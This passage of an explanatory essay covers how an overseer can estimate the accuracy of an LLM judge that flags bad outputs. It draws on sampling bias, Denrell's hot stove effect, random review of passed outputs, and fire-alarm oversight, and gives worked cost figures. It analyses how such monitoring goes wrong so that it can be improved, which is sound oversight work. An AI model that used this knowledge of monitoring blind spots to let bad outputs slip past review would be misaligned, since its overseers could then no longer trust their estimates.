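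Suppose the overseer spends $2,000 to review 60 flagged outputs and 40 passed ones. On average, 40 of the flagged outputs are bad and 20 are good, while fewer than one of the passed outputs is bad. If the overseer treated these 100 outputs as a representative sample, it would estimate the judge's sensitivity at about 99% and its specificity at about 66%, when the true figures are 90% and 95%.

An overseer who trusted those figures would try to reduce false alarms. Raising the judge's threshold does reduce them, and reviews of the flagged outputs would seem to confirm that the change was working. The table uses the original costs again.

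| Threshold | Flags that are correct | Misses, as a share of all outputs | Cost per output without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 67% | 1.0% | $1.25 |
| 2.04 | 81% | 1.9% | $1.98 |
| 2.50 | 92% | 3.3% | $3.40 |

The only evidence that the experts see improves at each step, while the cost of the judge's mistakes nearly triples.

### The hot stove effect

A similar bias arises when the results of early reviews determine how many more the overseer orders. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect. People and organisations tend to repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. They find out when they have overrated an option, because they try it again, but never learn that they have underrated one, because they avoid it. Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even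 when the learner does not dislike risk.

In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) shows that the bias remains when a bad impression reduces further trials rather than ending them. His example is a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires some from another when it cannot fill its posts.

In his main illustration, a learner tries an option whose average payoff is zero. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and only one more if it is negative. If the first two samples average +1, ten more bring the expected final average down to +1/6. If they average −1, one more raises it only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the expected final average is too low, at −0.141 if the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The learner's arithmetic is correct, and the bias comes entirely from letting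 the first results decide the sample size.

The bias reverses direction for an overseer, who orders more reviews after bad results. Suppose the service handles many kinds of request, 10% of the outputs of each kind are bad, and experts first review ten outputs of each kind. About 35% of these samples contain no bad outputs. If the overseer stops reviewing those kinds and orders 90 more reviews for each of the others, the estimated rate of bad outputs averages 6.9% across all kinds. If the overseer also orders ten more reviews for each kind with no bad outputs in its first sample, the average rises to 8.6%, which is still too low.

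Denrell proves that, for any distribution of results, the final average is too favourable if good early results lead to smaller samples. The bias shrinks as the samples grow. A learner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule avoids the bias on average, but under normal distributions most such learners still end up with too favourable a view.

Focusing reviews on the kinds of request that look worst can still be sensible, since experts find the most mistakes there. The overseer only has to avoid pooling all the reviews into one average. The second batch alone gives an unbiased estimate for each kind of request, whatever the size of the batch, as long as there is always a second batch.

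### Reviewing a few passed outputs at random

Including a random sample of passed outputs corrects the overseer's estimates of the judge's accuracy because every miss then has a known chance of reaching an expert. The overseer can weight the reviews as before. In a stream of 100,000 outputs, each of the 60 reviewed flags stands for 225 flagged outputs, and each of the 40 reviewed passes stands for about 2,160 passed outputs. With these weights, the estimates of sensitivity and specificity centre on the true values of 90% and 95%.

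A single small sample still gives a very noisy estimate of the judge's sensitivity. About 63% of samples of 40 outputs that the judge passed contain no misses, and the measured sensitivity is then 100%. The overseer needs to collect reviews over a longer period to get a precise figure.

Such a sample can show what has changed when the flags alone would leave it ambiguous. Suppose the judge's flag rate falls from 13.5% to 9.5%. The service may have improved, with only 5.3% of its outputs now bad, or the judge may have deteriorated, now catching only half of the bad outputs. About 50% of the flags would be correct if the service had improved, and 53% if the judge had deteriorated. Experts would have to review thousands of flags to tell these rates apart.

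The difference is much larger among passed outputs, of which 0.6% are bad if the service improved and 5.5% are bad if the judge deteriorated. In a random sample of 100 passed outputs, experts would find three or more bad ones about 2% of the time if the service improved and 92% of the time if the judge deteriorated. Which of these happened also affects what the overseer should do, since 5.5% is above the 4.8% threshold for blocking.

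Continuous sampling need not be expensive. Reviewing one in 1,000 passed outputs costs 1.7 cents per output in the stream, slightly less than the judge itself. It would find about one miss per 100,000 outputs at the judge's current sensitivity and about five if that sensitivity fell to 50%. Sampling is useful for warning the overseer when misses become common, but not for preventing them, since it leaves 99.9% of them in place.

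### Complaints and inspections

An overseer can also wait for users to report mistakes. Political scientists have debated a similar choice in government since *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compared "police patrols" with "fire alarms". In a police patrol, legislators inspect, on their own initiative, a sample of what government agencies do. In a fire alarm system, they set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, and they step in when someone does.

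Cameron and Gordon (2021) restate the argument in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*. Legislators struggle to observe or assess what officials do, while the people affected often already know. Relying on complaints shifts the work of finding problems to those people, so legislators who seldom inspect agencies are not necessarily neglecting their duty. The prospect of a complaint may also deter officials from ignoring the legislature's wishes.

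The overseer can save money in the same way, by having an expert check user reports. Suppose 2% of users who receive a bad output report it. A stream of 100,000 outputs with 1,000 misses would then produce 20 reports, which an expert can check for $400. Finding 20 misses by random review would cost about $34,600.

This system's weakness is that it depends on who complains. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, studies officials who decide whether to grant people a benefit, such as a visa or a medical procedure. Someone who is wrongly refused will complain, but someone who wrongly receives the benefit has no reason to, so complaints reveal only wrongful refusals. Similarly, a guilty suspect does not report the police officer who failed to arrest him.

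Complaints also affect how officials decide. If complaints trigger most investigations, an official can avoid trouble by giving people what they ask for. In Prendergast's model, an organisation does best to ignore some justified complaints and investigate more of the cases in which nobody complained. This makes an honest refusal less risky for the official, but it moves inspections away from the cases where mistakes are most likely. Under some assumptions, the organisation investigates more often but corrects fewer mistakes.

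The team that sets an LLM judge's threshold may fear complaints, even though the judge does not. Suppose that 20% of users complain when the judge blocks a good output, and 2% report a bad output that it misses. At the judge's original threshold, the team receives 900 complaints about blocked outputs and 20 about misses. With each type of mistake weighted as before, misses account for 82% of the harm but only 2% of the complaints. If the team raised the threshold from 1.64 to 2.04, complaints would fall from 920 to about 410, but the total harm from mistakes would rise by more than half.

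People may also complain too much. Cameron and Gordon describe a study of American courts by Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec, in which a judge's dissent alerts the Supreme Court that a lower court may have departed from the Supreme Court's doctrine. A judge with extreme views may dissent over departures too minor to merit the Supreme Court's attention, and the Court may then start ignoring that judge's dissents. In elections, Cameron and Gordon find that a challenger's accusations against an incumbent can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort or expense. An expert can verify a user's report for $20, which is affordable for 20 reports but not for 20,000.

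Legislators also do not seem to rely on complaints alone. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) write that congressional committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) finds in an exploratory analysis that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. This evidence weakens the idea that legislators can rationally do without inspections, though it does not show that complaints are a bad source of information.

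User complaints are a far cheaper way than random review to find individual bad outputs that the judge missed, but the number of complaints depends on how many users notice a mistake and care enough to report it. If complaints doubled, the judge might be missing more bad outputs, or more users might have found the report button. Reviewing a random sample of the outputs the judge passed would show whether it was missing more, because the result does not depend on whether anyone complains.
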